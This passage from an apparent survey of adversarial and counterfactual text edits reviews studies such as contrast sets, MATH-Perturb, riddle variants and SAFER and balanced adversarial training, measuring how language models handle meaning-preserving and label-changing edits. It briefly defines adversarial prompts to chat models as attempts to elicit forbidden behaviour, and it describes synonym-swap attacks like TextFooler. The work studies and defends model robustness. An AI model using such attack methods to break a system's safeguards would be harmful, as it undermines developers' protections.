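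One practical solution is to use only texts with high annotator agreement, where even Plank accepts a single label. The altered texts need checking as well as the originals, because attacks can make texts harder to judge. *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust* (2023) had graduate students answer yes/no questions about passages, some of which TextFooler had altered. Their accuracy was 85% on the original texts and 74% on the altered ones, and their average confidence fell from 90% to 75%.

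### Intent to deceive

With chat models, "adversarial prompt" usually means a prompt written to elicit behaviour that the developer has forbidden, or, as *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* puts it, to break the model's alignment. Such a prompt need not be an edited version of another text, so there may be no original label to preserve.

In this sense, "adversarial" describes the writer's intent, which is separate from an edit's effect on the meaning or the label. Jia and Liang tried to mislead models by adding sentences that change a passage's meaning but not the correct answer. Garg and colleagues were not trying to deceive a classifier, but changing "straight" to "gay" produced the kind of error an attacker looks for. A tester therefore cannot determine how a model should respond from an edit's purpose and effect on meaning alone, and needs to know the correct answer to the edited text.

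## Tests in which the correct answer changes

Testers use label-changing edits mainly to detect over-stability, where a model keeps its original answer even though the correct answer has changed. They have to know the correct answer for each edited text, so most of these tests use edits that people have written and checked.

### Film reviews and inference pairs

Kaushik and colleagues built an early test of this kind from IMDB film reviews and SNLI sentence pairs. Two crowd workers revised each review to fit the opposite label without needless changes. One worker turned a passage positive by changing "worst" to "wildest" and a rating of three stars to eight. The researchers read every revision and rejected about 2%, because the sentiment had stayed the same or the text was spam. This left 2,440 reviews with an edited counterpart.

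For the inference pairs, workers edited either the premise or the hypothesis, and wrote a version for each of the two other labels. For example, a premise about a young man laughing in front of a grill entails "A man is outside". When a worker changed "grill" to "chair", the pair became neutral. Three other workers then checked each new pair.

Kaushik and colleagues trained classifiers only on original texts and tested them on both versions. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy. The SVM is a simple classifier that adds up weights for individual words, and the Bi-LSTM is an LSTM that reads the text in both directions.

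| Classifier and training data | Edited part | Original texts | Edited texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, 1,707 reviews | Review | 80.0% | 51.0% |
| Bi-LSTM, 1,707 reviews | Review | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| BERT, 1,707 reviews | Review | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| BERT, 500,000 inference pairs | Hypothesis | 90.4% | 74.3% |
| BERT, 500,000 inference pairs | Premise | 90.4% | 54.3% |

BERT performed well on the edited reviews, perhaps because it had learned from much more varied text before training on reviews. On inference pairs with edited premises, its accuracy fell by 36 points. Training on more original pairs was not enough to prevent this drop. A copy of BERT trained on only about 3,300 pairs with edited premises scored 66.3% on new pairs of the same kind, 12 points higher than the copy trained on 500,000 original pairs.

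### Why a shortcut fails on edited text

In the original data, "romantic" often appeared in positive reviews and "horror" in negative ones, and the SVM gave both words large weights. A worker who edits a negative review of a horror film to make it positive has no reason to remove "horror", so a classifier that relies on that word mislabels the edited review.

Suppose a classifier uses only words that the editors left alone. It must then give both versions of a review the same label, and since the correct labels differ, it is right about exactly one of them. Therefore

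accuracy on edited reviews = 1 − accuracy on original reviews.

An SVM that used only the words the workers left unchanged, and that scored 80% on the originals, would score 20% on the edited reviews. The real SVM scored 51%, so it must also have used some of the words that the workers changed.

With inference pairs, the effect can be calculated for a classifier that never sees the premise. Each hypothesis appears once with its original premise and twice with edited ones, and the correct label is different each time. The classifier gives the same answer all three times, so it is right exactly once. If it is right on a share a of the originals, its accuracy on the pairs with edited premises is

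(1 − a) / 2.

Kaushik and colleagues trained such a classifier on the hypotheses of the full SNLI training set. It scored 69.0% on the original pairs, so the formula predicts 15.5% on the edited ones. The measured score was 15.4%, far below the 35% from always choosing the most common label. BERT scored 54.3% on the same edited pairs, so it did use the premises, though not nearly as well as its 90.4% on the originals suggested.

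The hypothesis-only classifier did much better when the workers had edited the hypotheses, scoring 53.2%. The workers probably used the same telltale words as the people who wrote the original hypotheses. BERT's 74.3% on these pairs is therefore weaker evidence of understanding than it looks, and the edited premises are the stricter test.

### Contrast sets and consistency

Gardner and colleagues asked experts, in most cases the people who had built the dataset, to edit test items from ten datasets. They proposed a measure called contrast consistency, which gives a model credit for a contrast set only if it gets every item in the set right. For K sets,

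consistency = (1/K) · Σₖ 1[f(x′) = O(x′) for every x′ in set k],

where each set includes the original item. A program that labels every review positive gets half of the items right if each set contains one positive and one negative version, but its consistency is zero.

The table shows seven of the ten datasets. The first three columns of scores are for a model that was among the best at the time, such as BERT or RoBERTa. The last column shows people's scores before and after the edits, for the four datasets on which the researchers tested people. The scoring method varies by dataset, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

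| Dataset and task | Original items | Edited items | Consistency | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb: sentiment of film reviews | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 | 94.3 → 93.9 |
| PERSPECTRUM: does a statement support a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 | 91.5 → 90.3 |
| ROPES: applying a described cause to a new case | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 | 76.0 → 73.0 |
| Quoref: working out whom or what a text refers to | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 | 95.2 → 88.4 |
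| BoolQ: yes/no questions about a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 | Not tested |
| DROP: counting, sorting and arithmetic on a passage | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 | Not tested |
| UD English: which word a phrase belongs to | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 | Not tested |

The IMDb row shows that BERT mislabelled 6.2% of the original reviews and 15.8% of the edited ones, and failed 22.2% of the pairs. The first two rates add up to 22.0%, about the same as the share of failed pairs, so BERT almost never got both versions of a review wrong. Since there are only two labels and the edit changes the correct one, BERT must have given both versions the same label in nearly every failed pair.

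The last row of the table comes from sentences like "They demanded talks with local US commanders", in which the phrase beginning with "with" describes the talks. If the sentence ends "with great urgency" instead, the phrase describes the demanding. The model got both versions right in only 17.3% of cases. Gardner and colleagues conclude that its answer usually depended on the words up to "with" and not on what came after. The same model had scored 95.7% on a standard parsing benchmark, which had not revealed this problem.

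Gardner and colleagues' editors worked without consulting a model, although the researchers allow a few trial runs beforehand to find out which kinds of edit are worth the effort. If the editors had kept only the edits that BERT got wrong, BERT's score would be low by construction, and another model's score would depend on how closely its errors resembled BERT's. A drop on a contrast set is thus closer to an average over edits that experts consider important than to the worst case that an attack is designed to find.

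### Are the edited items just harder?

People's scores fell much less than models' scores on the edited items. This mostly rules out two other explanations for the models' drops, that the edits made the items harder for everyone or that the new labels were often wrong. On film reviews, people lost 0.4 points and BERT lost 9.6. On ROPES, people lost 3.0 points and the model lost 15.2.

The Quoref result is less clear, because human scores fell by 6.8 points and the model's by 15.1. Some of the model's drop may come from harder questions or faulty labels, although chance could explain part of the human drop if the sample was close to the minimum of 100 questions per version. The researchers served as the human testers, answering questions they had not written, so they probably did better than ordinary readers would.

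Nobody tested people on the edited DROP questions, where the model's score fell the most. The editors made some of these questions more complex by adding steps of reasoning, but the model scored 67.5 on those and only 47.3 on questions where the editors changed the order of events. Swapping which of two battles came first should add little difficulty for a human reader, so complexity alone is a poor explanation for the lower scores.

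Kaushik and colleagues' edited reviews were not inherently difficult to classify. An SVM trained on edited reviews reached 91.2% accuracy on new edited reviews, compared with 80.0% for an SVM trained and tested on original reviews. The SVM trained on originals had learned to rely on words that were poor predictors of the edited reviews' labels.

Like an adversarial test, a contrast set can reveal a model's failures but cannot confirm that it is competent, because no editor can label every neighbouring text. Gardner and colleagues call this "solely negative predictive power".

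### Edited maths problems

The classifiers in these two studies date from 2020 or earlier. Large language models can do far more, so researchers have since applied label-changing edits to harder material.

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a benchmark of American high-school competition problems. Twelve doctoral students edited each problem in two ways. A simple edit, usually a change of numbers, leaves the original solution method usable. A hard edit is also small, but the original method no longer works. Both edits change the answer, so a model that recites a memorised answer gets both versions wrong.

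One original problem asks for the probability that three people chosen at random from ten at a round table are in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. In the hard version, the three give presentations in a set order, and the first presenter must sit next to the second, and the second next to the third. There are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ordered choices. The second presenter can be any of the ten, and the two neighbours can present in either order, so 20 choices succeed and the probability is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes reasoned that the three only had to sit together, and answered 1/12.

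All 18 models scored lower on the hard edits than on the originals. The table shows the accuracy of five of them.

| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |

OpenAI's o1-mini scored no lower on the simple edits than on the originals, so it was evidently not reciting answers. Huang and colleagues report that it scored 16.49 points lower on the hard edits than on the simple ones. This comparison is better than one with the originals, because the answers to both edited versions are new.

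### Missing the edit or lacking the skill

A model may fail a hard edit because it treats the problem as the old one, or because it recognises the change but cannot solve the new problem. The scores alone don't show which, because the students deliberately made the hard versions more difficult, and a person who solved 94% of the originals might also do worse on them.

Huang and colleagues looked for signs of the original problem in the models' errors. The clearest sign, a wrong answer that would have been right for the original, accounted for 9 of o1-mini's 60 errors on the hard edits and 14 of GPT-4o's 169. But counting such answers misses cases where a model applies the old method and gets a different wrong answer. The researchers therefore also read a sample of 20 errors, and attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorised methods or assumptions that no longer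 applied. With so few errors, these estimates are rough. If 8 of 20 errors are of this kind, the true share could plausibly be from about 20% to 60%.

One original problem asks for all integers n that satisfy an equation. The edited version uses a harder equation and asks only for the smallest such n. In 5 of 20 attempts, o1-mini failed by listing all the solutions, as the original problem had asked. It clearly had the skill to answer correctly, since it had solved the harder equation.

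Another experiment gave each model the original problem and its solution before the hard version. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then solved 57 problems it had previously failed, which suggests that it had lacked a useful technique. It also failed 27 it had previously solved, which suggests that the old solution misled it. For o1-mini, gains and losses were equal, at 24 each. Some of these changes would probably have occurred on any second attempt, because o1-mini's answers to the same problem varied, so the numbers overstate both effects.

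These scores are for models from 2024. Huang and colleagues later added DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all from early 2025, to their leaderboard. Models have improved greatly at mathematics since then, so a lack of skill should now explain fewer failures. In January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro led Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026), a leaderboard for 500 problems from MATH, with 96.4%. But scores on unedited problems cannot show whether models have also become better at noticing edits. In MATH-Perturb, o1-mini solved 94% of the original problems but scored 16 points lower on the hard edits.

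### Edits that make a puzzle easier

Testers can reduce the role of skill by editing a famous puzzle so that the answer becomes obvious. In the usual jug puzzle, someone has to measure out four litres by pouring water between jugs of other sizes. If one jug holds exactly four litres, no pouring between jugs is necessary, and a model that describes a series of pours has not accounted for the change.

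*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 149 variants of 25 well-known puzzles, many of them nearly trivial. It reports near-perfect accuracy on the unmodified puzzles. On the variants, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 59.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%. The models often gave the well-known solution to the original puzzle even when it no longer applied.

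A longer prompt raised accuracy from 49.7% to 56.4% for Qwen 2.5 7B and from 26.8% to 36.9% for InternLM. Its instructions were to read the problem twice, avoid memorised solutions and check the answer against the question. The prompt contained no information about the puzzles, so the models must already have been able to solve the extra variants they got right.

Some of the other errors are debatable. In one variant, a dog crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without using the bridge or getting "a single fur wet". The intended answer is that the dog is bald, and the graders had to reject the answer that the river was frozen, even if it seemed plausible. The researchers reworded puzzles when a model found an unintended but valid answer. This made the correct answers clearer, but it also meant consulting models while editing, which Gardner and colleagues advise against.

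In another variant, three ants on the corners of a triangle all "randomly pick the clockwise direction". They all walk the same way, so the probability of a head-on collision is zero. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all answered 3/4, which is the solution to the classic puzzle in which each ant picks either direction. One reply contained a note that it was interpreting the phrase as "randomly pick a direction", so that model had detected the edit but treated it as a mistake. A human reader might do the same, because a random pick requires more than one option.

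In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) compared newer models with people. They removed the trick from 30 riddles. In one original riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is his horse's name. In the edited version, he rides out on Monday, as expected after a one-night stay. Nine models answered each riddle ten times, and 100 people answered six riddles each. The table gives the averages and the results for three of the models.

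| | Genuine riddles | Edited riddles |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |

The edits made the riddles much easier for people, so a lack of skill probably doesn't explain the models' drop. In 90.8% of their errors on the edited riddles, the models treated the riddle as if it contained a trick. The scoring also accepted unintended answers if they were logically valid, so the answer that the horse was named Sunday still counted as correct if the model added that the cowboy left on a Monday.

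Fascendini and colleagues also tested whether the models had memorised the riddles, by giving them the first 40% of each one and asking for the rest. The more accurately a model completed a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original version and the less likely it was to solve the edited one. Memorisation does not always lead to failure, though. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both reproduced 43% of the riddles almost word for word, yet Gemini solved most of the edited versions.

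The models ran without extended reasoning and had to give one answer with a one-sentence explanation, so they had little chance to reconsider. More reasoning might help considerably. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, o3 solved 48 variants that GPT-4o missed and missed only three that GPT-4o solved, although the two models differ in more than their reasoning. The riddle results are therefore good evidence about these models' quick answers but weaker evidence about what they can do with extended reasoning.

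### Training on edited texts

Kaushik and colleagues also trained classifiers on original and edited texts together. When each review has a positive and a negative version, the word "horror" appears equally often under both labels, so it no longer helps to predict them. BERT trained on a mix of about 3,400 original and edited reviews scored 95.1% on edited reviews, compared with 86.1% for BERT trained on the same number of originals. It scored slightly lower on original reviews (88.5% against 90.2%) but higher on reviews from two other sources, Amazon (85.1% against 80.0%) and Yelp (89.4% against 85.3%).

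In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, however, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) found that models trained on Kaushik and colleagues' edited pairs did no better on other inference datasets than models trained on a similar number of ordinary pairs, and were sometimes less robust. Joshi and He (2022) offer an explanation in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. The words that editors change do affect the label, but editors tend to make the same few kinds of change, so a model may learn to rely on those and neglect other valid evidence. For example, if editors nearly always made a review negative by replacing its adjectives, a classifier could learn to rely on adjectives and miss a remark that half the audience walked out.

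## Why robustness to one kind of edit can cost the other

Training on one kind of edited text can make a model worse at handling another. A model that learns to keep its answer when the wording changes slightly may also keep it when a slight change alters the correct answer. A test with only one kind of edit won't detect this trade-off.

Suppose three models each correctly classify all 100 texts in a test with two possible labels. Each text comes with one label-preserving edit and one label-changing edit. The table gives the number of correct answers for each model.

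| Model | Label-preserving edits | Label-changing edits | Both edits of the same text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes its answer | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Always changes its answer | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Changes its answer for some edits | 80 | 80 | 60 to 80 |

The third model makes 20 errors on each kind of edit. If the errors fall on the same 20 texts, it gets both edits right for the other 80. If they fall on different texts, it gets both right for only 60. In general, if the two scores are p and q, the share of texts with both edits right, or joint score, lies between

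max(0, p + q − 1) and min(p, q).

A joint score of 60% here means that on 40 texts the model changed its answer for both edits or for neither. On those texts, there is no evidence that it could distinguish an important edit from an unimportant one. The joint score extends contrast consistency to label-preserving edits, but it can't replace the two separate scores because it is zero for both of the first two models, whose faults are opposite.

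Real training can produce something like the first model. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a model that answers questions about medical images. When the researchers trained it only to give the same answer to different wordings of a question, it began to answer "Yes" to every question, whatever the image showed. Its answers were almost perfectly consistent but no more accurate than chance. To prevent this, the researchers added a term to the training objective that penalised wrong answers.

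### Fickle and obstinate examples

Chen and colleagues call an adversarial example in the narrow sense a fickle example. An obstinate example is a counterfactual in the gold-label sense for which the model still gives the answer that was right for the original text.

They illustrate both with an inference pair from MNLI. The premise is that employers are still driving, and the hypothesis is that employers have continued to operate motor vehicles. BERT classified this as entailment with 99.3% confidence. Replacing a few words with supposed synonyms, including "continued" with "incessant", changed its prediction to neutral with 94.7% confidence. Changing "employers" to "employee" in the hypothesis should have ended the entailment, since the premise mentions no employees, but BERT still predicted entailment with 99.5% confidence.

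### Distance and the gold label

Robustness training usually teaches a model to give the same answer to every input within some distance of the original. This is safe only if all those inputs have the same gold label. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call a distance measure misaligned with the oracle if a label-changing edit can be closer to the original than a label-preserving one. In symbols, there are inputs x₁ and x₂ with

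O(x₁) = O(x) and O(x₂) ≠ O(x), but dist(x, x₁) > dist(x, x₂).

The number of words an edit changes is a poor guide to whether it changes the label. "The movie is captivating" differs from "The film is riveting" by two words and is still positive, while "The film is tedious" differs by only one and is negative, so no limit on the number of changed words can include the first and exclude the second. If training covers only one-word changes, it leaves out "The movie is captivating", which may still fool the model. Training that covers two-word changes also includes "The film is tedious", and a model that learns to give every sentence in that range the same label will call it positive.

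A better distance measure would help, but Tramèr and colleagues show that building a perfectly aligned one is as hard as solving the task. Such a measure would always place a review closer to one with the same label than to one with a different label. A program could then classify any new review correctly by comparing it with one labelled review of each kind and choosing the label of the closer one.

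Their experiments used images of handwritten digits. A mathematical proof guaranteed that one network would keep its correct answer on 87% of the test images under any change within a set limit. When people redrew digits by hand into different ones, the network's accuracy was 12%. If the redrawn digits stay within the limit, such a low score is unavoidable, because the network must keep its old answer, now wrong, on every image the proof covers. *Do Counterfactual Examples Complicate Adversarial Training?* (2024) also found that robust image classifiers perform very poorly on small edits that change the true class.

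Attacks on text usually measure distance by comparing embeddings rather than counting words. Chen and colleagues expected the same problem with this measure, because two sentences can have similar embeddings but different meanings.

### Training against synonym swaps

To test this, they trained BERT and RoBERTa with the method from *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020). At each training step, SAFER randomly replaces words with near-synonyms from a list and keeps the original labels. The full method also classifies many randomly altered copies of each new text and chooses the most common label. If that label wins by a large enough margin, a proof guarantees that no combination of listed synonyms can change the result. With BERT, Ye and colleagues could guarantee the correct label for 87.35% of IMDB reviews.

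Longer synonym lists can lower accuracy on ordinary text. Ye and colleagues included synonyms of synonyms, so the list for "hard" might include "durable" by way of "tough". When they raised the limit from 100 to 1,000 synonyms per word, a simpler network's accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 88.09% to 67.54%.

Chen and colleagues attacked the trained models with synonyms and with antonyms. The synonym attack could replace any number of words and succeeded if the prediction changed. The antonym attack could replace only one word and succeeded if the prediction stayed the same. They left neutral pairs out of the antonym attack because an antonym may well leave such a pair neutral. The table gives the attack success rates on MNLI, so lower numbers are better. A2T is another training method.

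| Training | BERT, synonyms | BERT, antonyms | RoBERTa, synonyms | RoBERTa, antonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.6% | 57.5% | 30.9% | 55.9% |
| SAFER | 10.6% | 63.3% | 10.0% | 67.2% |
| A2T | 21.7% | 56.5% | 19.8% | 56.8% |

SAFER made both models much harder to fool with synonyms but easier to fool with antonyms. Antonym edits fooled them 6 and 11 points more often, well above the variation between training runs. BERT's accuracy on unedited pairs fell only from 84.0% to 83.8%, so an ordinary benchmark would not have shown the change. On the Quora question pairs, SAFER cut the rate at which synonym edits fooled BERT from 21.2% to 4.8% and raised the rate for antonym edits from 44.9% to 50.1%.

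Misalignment may not be the whole explanation. SAFER draws its replacements from a list of near-synonyms, which probably included few of the antonyms used in the attack. The models may instead have learned a broader rule than the training intended, such as that replacing a word seldom matters. Consistent with this, when Chen and colleagues trained on smaller batches, updating the model after fewer examples, the synonym rate fell further and the antonym rate rose. They suspect that the models overfitted to the synonym swaps.

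### A method with almost no cost

A2T, which Yoo and Qi (2021) introduced in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, lowered the synonym rate with almost no effect on the antonym rate. If A2T were simply a milder treatment than SAFER, with the same ratio of harm to benefit, BERT's antonym rate would have risen by about 3 points and RoBERTa's by about 6. Instead, BERT's fell by 1 point and RoBERTa's rose by 1. On the Quora pairs, BERT's antonym rate fell from 44.9% to 36.3%, while RoBERTa's rose by 2 points. Chen and colleagues don't report how much A2T's results varied between runs, so the small differences mean little.

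Chen and colleagues do not explain why A2T does less harm than SAFER, but the two methods differ in several ways. SAFER randomly alters the training sentences throughout training. A2T first trains on unaltered texts, then searches for edited versions that fool the current model and adds them to the original data. By default, Yoo and Qi add only enough to equal 20% of the training set. Their attack also rejects edits that a similarity model scores as too different from the original. The model therefore still trains on intact sentences, in which single words often decide the label, and probably on fewer edits that have changed the meaning by mistake.

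### Do the antonym swaps change the label?

Antonym swaps don't always change the gold label, though the antonym attack assumes they do. Changing "great" to "bad" in the premise about the weather left the entailment intact, so a model that keeps its answer is right, but the attack counts it as fooled. The search makes this problem worse because it looks for swaps that leave the prediction unchanged, and for a good model many of those will also leave the correct answer unchanged. Chen and colleagues say that antonyms change the meaning most of the time, but they give no human labels for the swaps. The antonym rates are therefore probably too high for every model. Some of SAFER's increase could even come from models correctly keeping their answers more often when an antonym doesn't change the label.

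Another test added or removed negation, for example changing "I can do it" to "I can't do it". SAFER made models more vulnerable to these edits on the Quora pairs but had no significant effect on MNLI.

Edits with human labels give better evidence. In *CLINE*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2021) tested BERT and RoBERTa on contrast sets before and after training them with FreeLB, a method that shifts word embeddings slightly in the direction that most increases the model's loss while keeping the label. The table shows accuracy, and its adversarial texts came from TextFooler.

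| Model and task | Adversarial texts | Label-changing human edits |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, film reviews | 88.7% → 91.9% | 89.8% → 87.7% |
| BERT, inference | 48.6% → 56.1% | 73.0% → 71.4% |
| RoBERTa, film reviews | 93.9% → 95.2% | 93.0% → 92.6% |
| RoBERTa, inference | 55.1% → 58.1% | 75.2% → 74.6% |

All four comparisons point to a trade-off, but the losses are small, and those for RoBERTa could easily be due to chance. In one review that only the FreeLB version of BERT misclassified, the writer remembers the Muppets fondly but says this film made them dizzy. Wang and colleagues suggest that the training taught the model to treat the few negative phrases as noise.

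### Training on both kinds of edit

Chen and colleagues' remedy, Balanced Adversarial Training, uses synonym and antonym edits together. For each training text x, a program makes a synonym version x_f and an antonym version x_o. The model is then trained to minimise

L = classification loss + λ · max(0, d(x, x_f) + m − d(x, x_o)),

where d is the distance between the model's internal representations of two texts, and λ sets the weight of the second term. That term is zero only when the antonym version is further from the original than the synonym version by at least the margin m. If m is 1, the synonym version is at distance 0.2 and the antonym version at 0.3, the term equals 0.9. Moving the antonym version out to 0.8 lowers it to 0.4. Training thus tries to correct the misalignment by changing the distances themselves.

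On MNLI, this lowered BERT's antonym rate from 57.5% to 34.3% and its synonym rate from 36.6% to 25.7%, with no loss of accuracy on unedited pairs. RoBERTa's antonym rate fell from 55.9% to 33.0%, but its synonym rate fell only from 30.9% to 27.5%. The balanced models therefore had lower rates than ordinarily trained models on both attacks, but their synonym rates were still much higher than those of SAFER's models, which were about 10%.

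Some of the improvement on the antonym attack may come from models that now change their answers after any antonym swap, because the method treats every antonym version as different from the original, even when the gold label is the same. When the label is the same, this would be a new over-sensitivity, but it would count as progress under the antonym attack. Human labels for the antonym versions would show how much of the improvement is real.

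Wang and colleagues also trained RoBERTa on synonym and antonym versions and tested it on human-written edits, which avoids this problem. Contrast consistency rose from 87.1% to 88.5% on film reviews and from 65.0% to 72.2% on PERSPECTRUM. Accuracy on film reviews edited by TextFooler also rose, from 93.9% to 94.7%. The gains are mostly modest, and some may come from the method's extra training on books and Wikipedia.

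A more recent study applied the idea to reward models, which score a chatbot's answers so that developers can train the chatbot to produce better ones. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, had a language model rewrite answers to make them better or worse in one respect, such as factual accuracy. The reward model learned to score the better version higher. To teach it what to ignore, the researchers also took pairs of answers and attached them to an unrelated question. Neither answer was any use there, so the two deserved equal scores. If Δ is the difference between the scores and σ(Δ) is the resulting probability that the first answer is better, each such pair adds

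−½ · [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

to the loss, which is lowest when Δ is zero.

Adding pairs with equal scores improved average accuracy on RewardBench, where the model picks the better of two answers, and on reWordBench, which repeats such comparisons after meaning-preserving edits. So teaching the model to ignore irrelevant features did not, on average, make it worse at recognising quality. But RewardBench compares whole answers, so a model could do well on it and still miss a one-word change. Even with the full method, accuracy was about a fifth lower on reWordBench than on RewardBench.

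### Both failures in newer models

Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, edited 50 programming problems from the practice site LeetCode and asked six models to solve them. They ran the models' programs on the original problems' tests, so a pass means the program still solves the original problem. They tested the reasoning models in only some conditions, and the two main results come from GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

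Even with 90% of the words in the problem text deleted, 85% of the programs passed, about as many as with the full text. (The paper also describes the procedure as deleting 10% of the remaining words in each of ten steps, which would remove only about 65%.) The models could often recognise the problem from the name of the function they had to write. When Ismailov and Asanova replaced the name with a neutral word, the pass rate fell to 65%.

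It's debatable whether passing is a success here. A nearly empty problem has no single correct solution, so the deletion doesn't clearly preserve or change the gold label. A careful programmer might ask for the missing text, but the prompt required code.

When an edit should have changed the program, such as replacing "max" with "min", only 54% of the models' programs failed the original tests. Ismailov and Asanova count such a failure as adapting to the change. Some of these programs may have been wrong, since the models failed on 8% to 15% of the unedited problems. On the other hand, some edited problems may still have had solutions that passed the old tests. Measuring how often the models solved the edited problems would have required new tests for each one.

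Replacing the function name also lowered the pass rate after these edits, from 46% to 34%. The name therefore seems to help models solve damaged problems, but also to make them overlook changes to a problem.

Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026), in *MAWILE*, measured both failures more directly, in language models that judge other models' answers. Their invariant flip rate is the share of meaning-preserving edits that change the judge's verdict by more than a set tolerance. Their degradation detection rate is the share of damaging edits, such as an inserted factual error, that lower the verdict. The table shows results for scoring conversations from 1 to 10 and for deciding whether solutions to GSM8K maths problems are correct.

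| Judge | Conversations: flips | Conversations: detection | Maths: flips | Maths: detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 12.2% | 68.9% | 0.6% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 5.7% | 65.4% | 0.7% | 54.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.4% | 53.0% | 3.6% | 9.2% |

On conversations, the judges that flipped their verdicts more often also detected more damage, which is consistent with a trade-off. Part of this pattern may be noise. Hassell and colleagues counted any lower score as a detection, at least in the audit they describe in detail, so a judge whose scores vary at random will detect some damage by luck. DeepSeek's verdicts changed in 4.0% of repeated runs on unedited conversations, and Gemma's in 0.1%.

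The pattern does not hold on maths. Gemma changed its verdict most often after meaning-preserving edits and detected the fewest damaging edits, while DeepSeek did best on both measures. Such changes were rare for all three judges, but even DeepSeek missed about a third of the damaging edits. A test with only meaning-preserving edits would have made all three look reliable.

If each conversation had one edit of each kind, DeepSeek would handle both correctly in 57% to 69% of cases and Gemma in 51% to 53%. DeepSeek would therefore have the higher joint score, even though it flips five times as often as Gemma. The ranges for DeepSeek and GPT-5.6 Luna overlap, so the separate rates don't show which of the two would score higher.

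Language models made and checked many of these edits, so some of the "damaged" answers may not have been worse. Changing the model that made the edits also lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's detection rate on maths from 54.9% to 41.1%, while its flip rate stayed at 0.7%.

Models that match images with captions do not follow a strict trade-off either. In *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025), the better models scored paraphrased captions consistently and gave lower scores to captions whose meaning had changed. SigLIP models were less stable under paraphrase, and some performed close to chance at ranking the original caption above the changed one.

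These comparisons cover both over-sensitivity and over-stability, but they can't show that one causes the other because the models differ in size, data and training. Chen and colleagues' experiment is better evidence of causation, since they trained the same models in different ways. To run a similar experiment on a current model, researchers could train several copies with increasing amounts of label-preserving edits, then measure both scores and the joint score on edits that people had labelled.

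## Adversarial examples that change the meaning

In one Rotten Tomatoes review, a film's makers "deliver a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". TextFooler changed the end to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and BERT's prediction moved from positive to negative. Under TextFooler's rules, this counts as a successful attack and a failure by BERT, because the prediction changed and the similarity scores were high enough. Morris and colleagues, however, list the edit as failing to preserve the meaning. "Baffling" and "sappy" are criticisms, and someone who read only the edited sentence would probably call it negative too, so BERT's answer was reasonable.

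### Correcting a success rate

Suppose a tester attacks 1,000 reviews that a sentiment classifier has labelled correctly, and the prediction changes for 800 of them. The tester reports an attack success rate of 80%. Readers then label the 800 edited reviews and find that 300 of the edits changed the gold label. Without those,

valid attack success rate = (800 − 300) / 1,000 = 50%.

In the 300 counterfactuals, both the gold label and the classifier's prediction changed. Because these reviews have only two possible labels, the new predictions must also be correct. If there were three labels, some could still be wrong.

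The corrected rate may understate how vulnerable the classifier is, because TextFooler stops at the first edit that changes the prediction. A longer search might have found label-preserving edits for some of the 300.

### Ratings of meaning

Morris and colleagues took 100 successful edits for each attack and dataset and had ten crowd workers rate each edit. The workers saw the original and edited texts side by side, with the differences highlighted, and rated whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers required an average of at least 4 ("agree"). TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28, and those of an attack that searches with a genetic algorithm averaged 2.70. The wording of the question matters because people tend to call two texts "similar" when they share most of their words, even if they differ in meaning.

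In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) had crowd workers rate whether single-word substitutions by four attacks on BERT preserved meaning. For each attack, the workers saw 100 pairs of words on their own and another 100 in a short stretch of the text. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 5 means "somewhat agree", every attack averaged below 4. PWWS, which takes synonyms from the dictionary database WordNet, scored 3.83 without context and 2.70 with it.

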